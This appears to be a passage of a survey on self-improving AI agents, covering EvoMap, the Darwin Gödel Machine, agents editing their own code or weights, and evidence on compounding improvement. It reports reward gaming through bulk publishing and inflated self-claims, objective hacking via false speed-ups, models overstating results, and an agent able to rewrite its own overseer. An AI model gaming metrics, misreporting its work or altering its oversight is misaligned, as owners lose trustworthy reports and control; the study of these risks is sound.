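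EvoMap tries sharing on a much larger scale, among agents with different owners. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent with a new task searches its own store and then a central Hub for a suitable asset. If it finds none, it creates one and can publish it. One kind of asset, a "Gene", gives general guidance for one type of task. A Gene for programs that keep timing out might include advice on where to look, a ban on touching the project's version history and a requirement that the project's tests pass. Another kind, a "Capsule", holds a particular solution, such as the code change that fixed one of these faults, along with the error message that should bring it up again. Agents built on different models can use the same asset. *LongWoF-Bench* (2026), for example, describes giving Genes from Claude Opus to models from Google and MiniMax.

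*From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes* (2026) defines a Capsule as

κ = (q, G, T, o, V, ℓ)

where *q* describes the task, *G* is the set of Genes used, *T* records the actions and *o* the outcome. *V* is the record of tests, and ℓ points to the earlier assets or events from which the Capsule came. The design therefore provides for matching contexts, checking the solution and tracing its origin.

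In practice, all three worked poorly. Ye and colleagues collected 47 days of data covering 128,054 agents, 799,389 Genes and 792,481 Capsules, and found that 98% of the assets had never been called. They attributed much of this to EvoMap's rewards. Agents earned credits when the Hub approved an asset, even if nobody used it, so they could earn more by publishing in bulk.

Sharing could still be useful despite the 98% figure. The remaining 2% is about 32,000 assets, which agents called hundreds of times each on average, and agents successfully reused 97% of the Capsules they called. Testing whether the network helps would require comparing agents with and without access to it.

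The checks were even weaker. EvoMap relies on the test commands included in each Gene. Ye and colleagues ran these commands without the Capsule, since a test that passes without the solution cannot be testing it. 66.0% of Genes had no test commands, and another 18.2% had only trivial ones, such as printing text. In their abstract, they combine the two groups and report that "over 84%" of approved assets used vacuous tests, but most of those Genes had no tests at all. The tests in the remaining 15.8% failed without the Capsule, as they should, though this does not show that they were thorough.

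EvoMap also gives each asset a quality score, which decides whether other agents can find it:

score = 0.35 × publisher's claims + 0.30 × use + 0.20 × votes + 0.15 × freshness

Most assets had no users and no votes, so the score depended mainly on the publisher's claims, such as how confident it was and how few lines it had changed. Ye and colleagues published summaries of academic papers in place of solutions. With the most favourable claims, these summaries scored higher than 75% of approved Capsules. With typical claims they still beat 65%, so lying added fairly little, and the more serious problem is that they scored so well without solving anything.

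When an agent creates or repairs a Capsule, EvoMap is supposed to log an event that links it to the Genes it came from. The data contained only 95 such events, or about one for every 8,300 Capsules. Without these links, it is hard to find every asset that descends from a faulty one, or to remove malicious skills that have spread through a library.

Ye and colleagues suggest simple steps, such as running the tests independently and checking claimed changes against the version history. These would catch empty tests and false claims, but they would not show that a Capsule suits the next project, which may use it in ways its publisher never encountered, as Pidgin did with the empty list. An agent that borrows a solution therefore has to test it again in its own project.

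## How does a program rewrite itself?

An agent's harness is ordinary program code, so an agent that can repair other people's programs can also repair its own. In practice, the old version edits a copy of itself, and the edited copy must then pass an acceptance gate. Designs differ in which version writes the next one, how that version is tested, and which parts of the system the agent cannot change.

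### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs, and it keeps an archive of many agents, whereas most software has a single current version.

The archive begins with one simple agent. It has a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Each round then tries to add an agent:

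1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour agents with high scores and few children.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including its attempted repair and the results of the hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and this copy is the child.
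4. The child attempts 10 tasks, to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent.

The staged tests save a lot of money. Testing one child on 60 tasks cost about $350, so 200 tasks would cost nearly $1,200, and testing all 80 children in a run on 200 tasks would cost over $90,000. The whole run cost about $22,000.

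The rule for choosing a parent gives each agent a weight:

weight = sigmoid(10 × (score − 0.5)) / (1 + number of children)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents in the archive. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A child counts only if it can still edit code.

Suppose one agent solves half its tasks and has four children, while another solves 30% and has none. The first has a weight of 0.50/5 = 0.10 and the second has a weight of 0.12/1 = 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become the next parent. If neither had children, the stronger agent would be about four times as likely to be chosen as the weaker one. The system therefore concentrates on a strong agent for a few rounds and then increasingly tries others.

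The acceptance gate is loose because joining the archive only gives an agent the chance to have children. Even so, only about half of the children in the main run passed, because the rest could no longer edit code. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A gate that required an improvement every round would have discarded both, along with all their descendants, including the best agent.

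The agents can edit their tools, instructions and working steps, but not the models' weights, the diagnosis step, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. An agent therefore can't make its own test easier. The diagnosis step does use the hidden tests, which could let a child agent pass by storing the answers, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

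### What the rewriting achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. One, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real faults in open-source Python projects, which people have checked are solvable. The other, Polyglot, consists of programming exercises in six languages.

On SWE-bench, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to solve tasks and to edit themselves, and their score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in about two weeks. On Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks and Claude wrote the edits. The score there rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small set of tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full benchmark is the fairer measure because it includes tasks that played no part in choosing the agents. The SWE-bench result has no such check, since the same 200 tasks also served to rank the best agents.

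For comparison, the best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked by April 2025 scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model, so the Darwin Gödel Machine roughly matched a hand-built design. Both of its models are now well out of date, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the final scores.

Most of the edits were ones a human engineer might have tried. The agents gained a tool that could view a few lines of a file and replace a piece of text, so they no longer had to overwrite whole files. They also began attempting a task several times and having a model pick the best attempt. Another edit added a check for answers that were empty or changed only the test files.

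Some of these improvements also helped other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the harness that had evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original harness. o3-mini solved 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. The harness that evolved on Polyglot raised the scores of two Claude models by only a little more than one point each. An owner who replaces the model therefore has to measure the benefit of earlier edits again.

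### Building only on the best version

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a simpler design. The system also keeps an archive, but the best agent so far always writes the next version by editing its own code. It looks through earlier results, chooses an improvement and makes it.

"Best" takes account of cost and speed as well as correct answers:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

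Costs above $10 count as $10. The system stops the agent after 300 seconds and halves U if the agent runs out of time. The formula can therefore score a quick wrong answer above a slow correct one. For example, a wrong answer that costs $1 and takes one minute gets 0.43, while a correct answer that costs $5 but hits the time limit gets 0.31.

Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% and finished at 51%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% in round 9 and 27% in round 13. With only 50 tasks, chance can easily move a score by seven points, but the overall rise is too large to dismiss as luck. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early gain came from faster file editing, which helps more than usual under a five-minute limit.

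The system made little progress on difficult mathematics and science questions. The agent often passed these to o3-mini, which was already good at them. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that added reasoning steps interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning. They also found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a poor first suggestion could lead to a series of variations on it.

The design includes an overseer, a language model that checks on the working agent every 30 seconds by default. It looks for signs that the agent is stuck in a loop or has drifted from its task. It can send the agent a message or, in serious cases, stop it. However, the agent can rewrite the overseer's code, so an owner who relies on the overseer for safety would want to move that code where the agent can't change it.

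### Making the improvement step editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at improving itself. This is plausible for a coding agent, because editing its own code is a programming task. It is much less plausible for other work, since an agent can learn to write better poems without learning anything about programming.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by putting two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. At the start, the meta agent receives the code's location, the results of earlier tests, the number of rounds left and an instruction to change any part of the code. There is no fixed diagnosis step like the one o1 performs in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

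In these experiments, first published in March 2026 and revised in November, the meta agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track performance. On Polyglot, the system improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed it specifically for programming. It also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots, and these gains carried over to held-out tasks.

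In the main experiments, the program could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parents, and the models' weights stayed the same. A side experiment let the program try to improve the rule for choosing parents.

An editable meta agent is harder to check than an editable task agent. An edit that damages the task agent should lower its score at the next test, but if an edit damages the meta agent, the current version may score as well as before and the harm may appear only in its descendants. Testing the meta agent therefore requires testing the versions it produces, which takes more rounds and more computation.

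### Separating the editor from the edited

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, keeps the two roles in separate programs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner agent that works on tasks such as training a model to reach a target or finding a better algorithm, and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's code. In the main run, the outer agent was a product that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, and it did not change during the run. The inner agent therefore never edited itself, although the paper calls the process recursive self-improvement.

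The inner agent sees one score while it works, but AIDE² judges its final answer by another score, computed on data the agent can't see. Every version gets the same dollar budget for each task, so none can win by spending more. A rewrite replaces the current version only if its average hidden score is higher. This rule is stricter than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but chance can still affect which version wins. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky score can send the rest of the search in the wrong direction.

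Over eight days the outer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed 99 rewrites of an inner agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. AIDE² accepted seven, which raised the average grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final version on four benchmarks that the run had not used. Higher scores are better in each row.

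| Benchmark | Kind of task | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimisation problems from programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench | Machine-learning research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 | Improving a weather-forecasting model | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

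The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tests. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the weather result comes from one task that each agent attempted three times.

Several of the accepted changes addressed familiar problems. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so it tended to get stuck refining one idea. The final agent switches between five strategies, such as cautious edits or aggressive rewrites. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

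Other changes did nothing useful. One new rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent chose. They also say it is unclear which parts of the final agent matter. An owner has to maintain and check the useless code too.

Another change affected the scoring. One task's hidden scoring program crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the outer agent patched the inner agent to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair of a fault the agent could have exploited, and it does seem reasonable. But it also suggests that the agent's code could affect a score used to decide whether to accept that code. Separating the two scores was meant to prevent this.

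The final agent also produced fewer false speed-ups, a form of objective hacking. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code that run on graphics chips. They timed each piece by itself, then put it into real training programs to see how much of the gain remained. They classed 55% of the starting agent's 38 cases as false speed-ups, compared with 32% of the final agent's and 39% of the human-built agent's. The human-built agent had only three more false speed-ups than the final agent.

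These September figures differ from those in Weco's first announcement, which reported a fall from 63% to 34%, according to The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026). Both sets of figures show a fall, but its size probably depends on how Weco selected and judged the cases.

### Teaching and editing the model itself

None of these systems changes the model's weights. Ren and colleagues describe changing the weights as a slower method that can spread an improvement across many kinds of task. It can also save the agent from having to load a note or follow an extra step every time.

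One approach is for a model to write its own training material. In June 2025 Zweiger and colleagues introduced SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), in which a model reads a new text and writes, for example, a list of facts that follow from it. An ordinary training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to fit this material. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for material that makes its updated version better at the task. The updated models could answer more questions about a text without access to it, but after a series of updates they got worse at answering questions about earlier texts.

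Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the training procedure altogether. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. The model could write short programs to read and change the weights, and run itself up to 20 times to compare answers before and after an edit. The software blocked every call that would train it in the usual way.

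The model's main fault was that it often failed to finish. In one session 80.5% of its answers reached the length limit, yet 96% of the answers it did finish were correct. It compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next, for 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, *u*. The model then edited two tables of weights in its eighth layer by the rule

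W ← W − 0.05 *uu*ᵀW

Here W is a table of weights that determines what the layer passes on, and *u* has length 1. *uu*ᵀW is the part of W that produces output along the direction *u*, and the edit removes 5% of it. An output of 2.0 along *u* therefore becomes 1.9, while output in directions perpendicular to *u* stays the same.

The model arrived at this edit after several failures. It first tried similar changes in later layers, where the two kinds of answers differed most, but these made its test results worse. The final edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each. The gain is statistically significant but small.

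Fan and colleagues then added a stronger check on edits. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested it once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use, and the model chose whether to submit or withdraw it. In the first eight sessions under this rule, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best edit, from the eighth session, raised accuracy by 6.6 points just by adding 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type.

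Much of the gain seems to come from the edited model finishing more of its answers. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space, while the edited model stopped and gave the correct answer. Finishing more answers helps users, but it doesn't show that the model learned any new mathematics.

Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over the eight sessions. But each session restarted from the original weights, so the eighth edit replaced the earlier ones rather than adding to them.

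Direct editing is in one respect easier to inspect than training, because each edit is a short program. An engineer can read exactly what it changed and reverse it. But as with other changes to weights, it is much harder to know what else the edit affects.

In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one table of weights with extreme random numbers. The copy then solved none of the 200 test problems. They gave the copy to the undamaged model and told it only that some values were corrupt. The undamaged model found the damaged table because one weight in it was 1,397 times the typical size. It then capped unusually large weights in that table and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original.

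The repair also worked on image tasks, although the model had tested it only on text. But the model had changed 19 undamaged tables, which made the repair worse. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged table, accuracy recovered to 55.0%. In this experiment, a healthy model repaired a damaged one, which is easier than a damaged model repairing itself.

Smaller models from the same family did badly when they tried to edit themselves. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model made random changes that left it unable to solve any of its test problems, and it withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so no test could have revealed the loss.

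## Does self-rewriting build on itself, or does it pick winners from many attempts?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds of self-editing. One explanation is that the agents got better at improving themselves, so good edits led to better edits later. The other is that most edits didn't help, a few did by chance, and the system kept building on the versions that scored well.

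A rising best score doesn't show whether self-rewriting builds on itself or picks winners from many attempts, because later versions inherit earlier gains either way. If it builds on itself, later agents should make better edits than the first agent would, and an edit should tend to help with the failure that prompted it. If progress comes from selection, the average edit should yield almost no gain, and progress should stop when the system stops selecting.

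The answer matters for predicting what such software will do next. An agent that keeps getting better at improving itself could improve faster over time, whereas selection needs a constant supply of attempts and gains less from each extra one. If the effects of edits follow a bell curve, the best of 10 edits is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is only about 2.5 above it.

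### Evidence for building

Zhang and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with three versions of it, each with a part removed or changed. All of them started from the same agent, which scored 14% on the small set of Polyglot tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
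| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most direct test of whether self-rewriting builds on itself. The archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed the same, but the first agent edited all its descendants, so no later agent could use its new abilities to make edits. The final score was lower than the full system's by 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 points on Polyglot. A single run's score can vary widely by chance, but luck seems an unlikely explanation on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

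The last row supports the other explanation, that the gains come from picking winners. The agents in that row edited themselves, but every working version replaced its parent whether or not it scored higher. Without selection, 80 rounds of self-editing achieved almost nothing.

*Hyperagents* allows a better test of whether self-rewriting builds on itself. Its system is an editable program containing a task agent and a meta agent that rewrites the program. Zhang and colleagues first let the system improve at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. They then moved the resulting meta agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce a better grader and could not change itself during those rounds.

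Over five runs, the original meta agent's best graders had a median accuracy of 0.0, compared with 0.630 for the transferred program's. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent. The transfer therefore mostly carried over a procedure for making improvements, including the memory and performance tracking that the meta agents had written for themselves.

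The jump from 0.0 to 0.630 exaggerates the benefit, though. The starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from correcting the format. The head start also mostly disappeared when the meta agents could keep editing themselves. After 200 rounds, the transferred programs reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. If improvements compounded strongly, the lead should have grown.

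Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Wu, Xu and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in their 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. Zhang and colleagues' experiments do show that a program can learn a way of improving that is useful on a different job. Selection among random edits to the task agent would not explain this.

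### Did the edits repair the failures that prompted them?

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined individual edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs. For most edits, the system had picked one of the parent agent's failed tasks at random and used the record of that failure to propose a change. If the record guided the change, the child agent should solve that task more often than it solves the parent's other failed tasks.

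Suppose a child solves 3 of the 30 tasks its parent failed. If the prompting failure had no influence on the edit, the chance that it is among the three is 3/30, or 10%. For child *m*, call this share *q*ₘ. The number of repairs to expect by chance is then

expected repairs = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*₁₄₅

for the 145 edits that produced a working child and had a result for the prompting task. The comparison stays within each child, so it doesn't matter how good the child is or how hard the tasks are.

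The sum was 16.4, but the children repaired only 12 of the failures that had prompted them. Their success rate was 8.3% on those tasks and 11.6% on the parents' other failures. The difference could easily be chance, so there is no reason to think that seeing a failure made it harder to repair, but there was no sign that it helped either. In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 eligible edits repaired the failure that had prompted it, when 2.8 repairs were expected.

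He estimates that the test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

It also does not show whether an edit was useful. The system requested general improvements, and an edit that helps equally with every failure has no special effect on the one that prompted it. Early in the SWE-bench run, for example, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was sensible for all three: a tool for editing a range of lines instead of overwriting the whole file. The agent that wrote the code saw only the proposal, not the failure, and the proposal may have left out useful details.

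The effect of edits on the overall score is therefore more informative. Of the 58 tasks in the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6. Across 39 edits, each edit changed the score by an average of +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the true average could well be zero.

The run without selection supports the same conclusion. It began at 20% and never got above 23.3%. About 26 of its 80 attempts produced a working agent, so an average gain of half a percentage point per edit would have added about 13 points. He's simulations, which allow for measurement noise, suggest that the average gain was at most about half a point and may have been zero.

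He simulated each run 2,000 times, with the true effects of edits averaging zero, to see whether the best score could still reach 50%. He used the system's own rules for choosing parents and estimated the spread of effects, the measurement noise and the share of working agents from the logs.

| Version | Actual best score | Median simulated best score | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
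| Full system | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.65 |
| First agent makes every edit | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 to 0.27 |

Selection alone can therefore produce these scores. The simulations don't prove that it did, because He took their settings from the same runs they were meant to reproduce. The ranges are also so wide that a single run can establish little. On SWE-bench, an 11-point gap between the full system and the version with a fixed editor could arise by chance.

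### What self-editing did improve

The simulated gap between those two versions was seven points, even though the average edit was worthless in both. Most of the gap probably comes from a real advantage of self-editing, which produced working agents more often. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit. Between the first and second halves of the run, the rate rose from 43% to 55% with self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% with the fixed editor. On Polyglot, the overall rates were 75% with self-editing and 23% with the fixed editor.

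Self-rewriting did build on itself in one sense, since the later agents were better at producing usable candidates. But the rate of usable candidates started at 43% and can't rise above 100%, so this improvement can increase their supply by a factor of at most about 2.3. He found no sign that better agents made more valuable edits. In the main run, the average change in score fell in later generations, though this may be partly because strong agents have fewer easy failures left to repair.

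He then had small models revise the written instructions they would follow when answering reasoning questions. The editor saw the failed question, the agent's response and the correct answer. This time, feedback did guide the edits. With ordinary instructions, 14 of 27 revisions repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

Even so, the average score fell by 19 points. In many of the revisions, the editor repaired one failure but caused several others by rewriting a line about the length and format of answers. The model then ran out of space or gave its answer in a form that the scoring program rejected.

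Results improved when He planted faulty rules in the instructions, such as one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Revisions then repaired the failure that prompted them 61% of the time, compared with 24% for other failures, and the average score rose by 5.4 points. One faulty rule had caused many failures, so correcting it helped with all of them.

A second study protected the format line and measured the results on held-out questions. For one model, showing the editor the failure itself instead of a similar one raised the chance of repairing it by 20 percentage points. For another, the gain was 7 points and not statistically significant. A third experiment tested an agent that wrote small programs. There, showing a similar failure was just as useful because the two failures usually had the same cause.

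He also ran the editing for eight steps, keeping a revision only if the score on a separate set of questions didn't fall. When the instructions contained the rounding rule, accuracy on held-out questions rose by 13 to 15 points, almost entirely because the editor removed the rule. With ordinary instructions, accuracy barely changed. The models were small and the faults artificial, but the results suggest that feedback is most useful when many failures share a cause that the editor can fix. Once that cause is gone, the next improvement may be much harder to find. The Darwin Gödel Machine's crude file-editing tool was probably a fault of this kind.

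### Judging an agent by its descendants

If edits are so unpredictable, it matters more which agent is edited next. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high scores, and Robeyns and colleagues' system always uses the best agent so far. But an agent that solves many tasks isn't necessarily a good starting point. Its score may be due to luck, or its code may have become hard to change. A weaker agent may have a new tool that only helps after another edit.

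Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judge an agent by its family, meaning the agent and everything descended from it. Ideally, they would know the expected score of the best agent that the family will eventually contain. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this knowledge would be enough to make the same decisions as the theoretical Gödel machine. The assumptions include repeatable tests, free proofs and an interest only in the final agent. In practice, the system estimates the family's promise from the results so far:

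promise = tasks solved by the family / tasks attempted by the family

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 24 each. The family has solved 78 of 180, or 43%. Agent B solves only 24 of 60, but its two children solve 33 each, so its family has solved 90 of 180, or 50%. A rule based on current scores would pick A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to pick B because B's family has the higher success rate. It chooses partly at random so that families with few results still get a chance. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can save money by stopping tests of a poor agent early.

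Wang and colleagues checked how well each measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure, 0.444 for that of Robeyns and colleagues, and 0.778 for the family measure (1 would be perfect). To keep the comparison fair, they left out the branch containing the best descendant when calculating the family measure. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. With equal weights, the family measure's lead was much smaller on SWE-bench (0.512 against 0.406 and 0.444) but still large on Polyglot.

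Better predictions led to somewhat better agents. All three systems started at 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and had at most 800 task attempts each. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, and Robeyns and colleagues' system 50.0%. The first two differ by only two tasks, and the third system ran into repeated errors before it had used half its budget. The saving in computation was clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

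A larger run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced an agent that solved 40.1% of 207 tasks not used in the search, up from 34.8% for its starting agent, so the improvement carried over to new tasks. A leading hand-built agent with the same model solved 39.6%, or one task fewer than the new agent. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine's main advance is in choosing among agents, and its results don't show that later agents made better edits.

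### Counting the cost of the search

Picking winners can still be worthwhile if the winner is useful for long enough. But searching for a better harness uses a lot of computation, and an owner could spend the same money on more attempts at the actual work. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run cost about $22,000, and an attempt at one task cost roughly $6, so the same money would buy about 3,800 more attempts. That is nearly four extra attempts per task if the owner has 1,000 tasks, but only about one for every 260 tasks if the owner has a million.

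Zhou and colleagues cite Wang et al. (2026), a separate study from the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper, on the importance of search budgets. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a comparison in which the search counted toward the budget. With equal budgets, evolving a harness did not consistently beat making several separate attempts at a task or repeatedly revising one answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes another useful control, in which the model revises its harness for just one task. If that does as well as a harness evolved over many tasks, the benefit probably comes from the extra computation and not from a reusable design.

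*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared original and optimised harnesses as the number of attempts per task increased. On all three benchmarks, the optimised harness's advantage shrank as attempts rose to 64 or 128. Much of the optimisation therefore seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally, rather than giving it new abilities. That reliability is still valuable to a user who wants one good answer, especially when it is hard to tell which of 64 answers is correct.

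In *TTHE* (2026), a system revised its harness while answering questions about databases, and its accuracy rose from 12% to 50%. When it started each batch of questions from the original harness, it still reached 44%, so 32 of the 38 percentage points gained did not depend on carrying improvements from one batch to the next. Extra computation alone was not enough, since asking the original agent each question ten times and taking a vote did not work as well as revising the harness. The reported gains also need checking on new tasks, because in *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) the final test score was lower than the best score seen during the search in 115 of 162 runs.

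### AI development as a whole

Companies that develop language models have a larger version of this loop, in which current models help people build the next ones. This larger loop can change the weights, the training methods and the harness together, so it may have more room to build on itself than a loop that changes only the harness.

The strongest evidence that self-rewriting builds on itself comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence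 that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human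 method, so their results are weaker evidence of AI's ability to invent.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in work that was still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. In these experiments people still chose the questions and judged the answers, and at Anthropic they also decide when faster progress calls for stronger precautions. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, for which people have already done much of that judging in writing the specification.

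## Can a program prove that its next version is safe?

Test scores and users' reactions come from a limited number of cases, so they can miss an important failure. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. A computer can also check the proof, so the owner doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. But someone first has to state exactly what the new version must do, and someone has to find the proof.

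### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part deals with the outside world, for instance by controlling a robot, while another searches for proofs. The program can rewrite both parts. It can also change its axioms, the statements it takes as given, and even its goal, if it can prove that the new goal is better by the standard of the old one. The hardware controls a few things that the program can't change, such as the clock.

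The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the goal. The goal is a formula, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step and *T* is the last step. The search produces candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. Before the machine can switch to a candidate at time *t*₁, it must prove that

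*u*(switch at *t*₁) > *u*(keep the current program at *t*₁)

The machine only has to prove which side is larger, which can be much easier than calculating either. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8.00 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than going hungry.

Schmidhuber calls any accepted rewrite "globally optimal" because the machine must first prove that switching now is better than keeping the current program. That comparison covers everything the current program might do later, such as finding a better rewrite, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. But the optimality depends on the machine's own axioms and search method, and a far better program may exist that the search would never find.

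The optimality theorem assumes that the goal can be written as a formula and that the axioms don't contradict one another. For the result to be useful, the axioms must also be true. If they describe the processor wrongly, for example, the proof may not hold for the actual computer.

The search is also extremely slow at first. It tries short programs that write proofs, giving longer programs a smaller share of the time. Suppose the program that would find the needed proof has 20 instructions, each chosen from 50 possibilities. Its share is 1 in 50²⁰, so the search could take about 10³⁴ times as long as running that program alone. The machine can speed up its own search only after finding a proof that the change is worthwhile.

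Later systems with similar names therefore do not require proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test results, as does the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber designed with Wang and colleagues. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) accepts statistical evidence of improvement.

### Why Rice's theorem leaves room for proof

Some good rewrites can't be proved good. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do.

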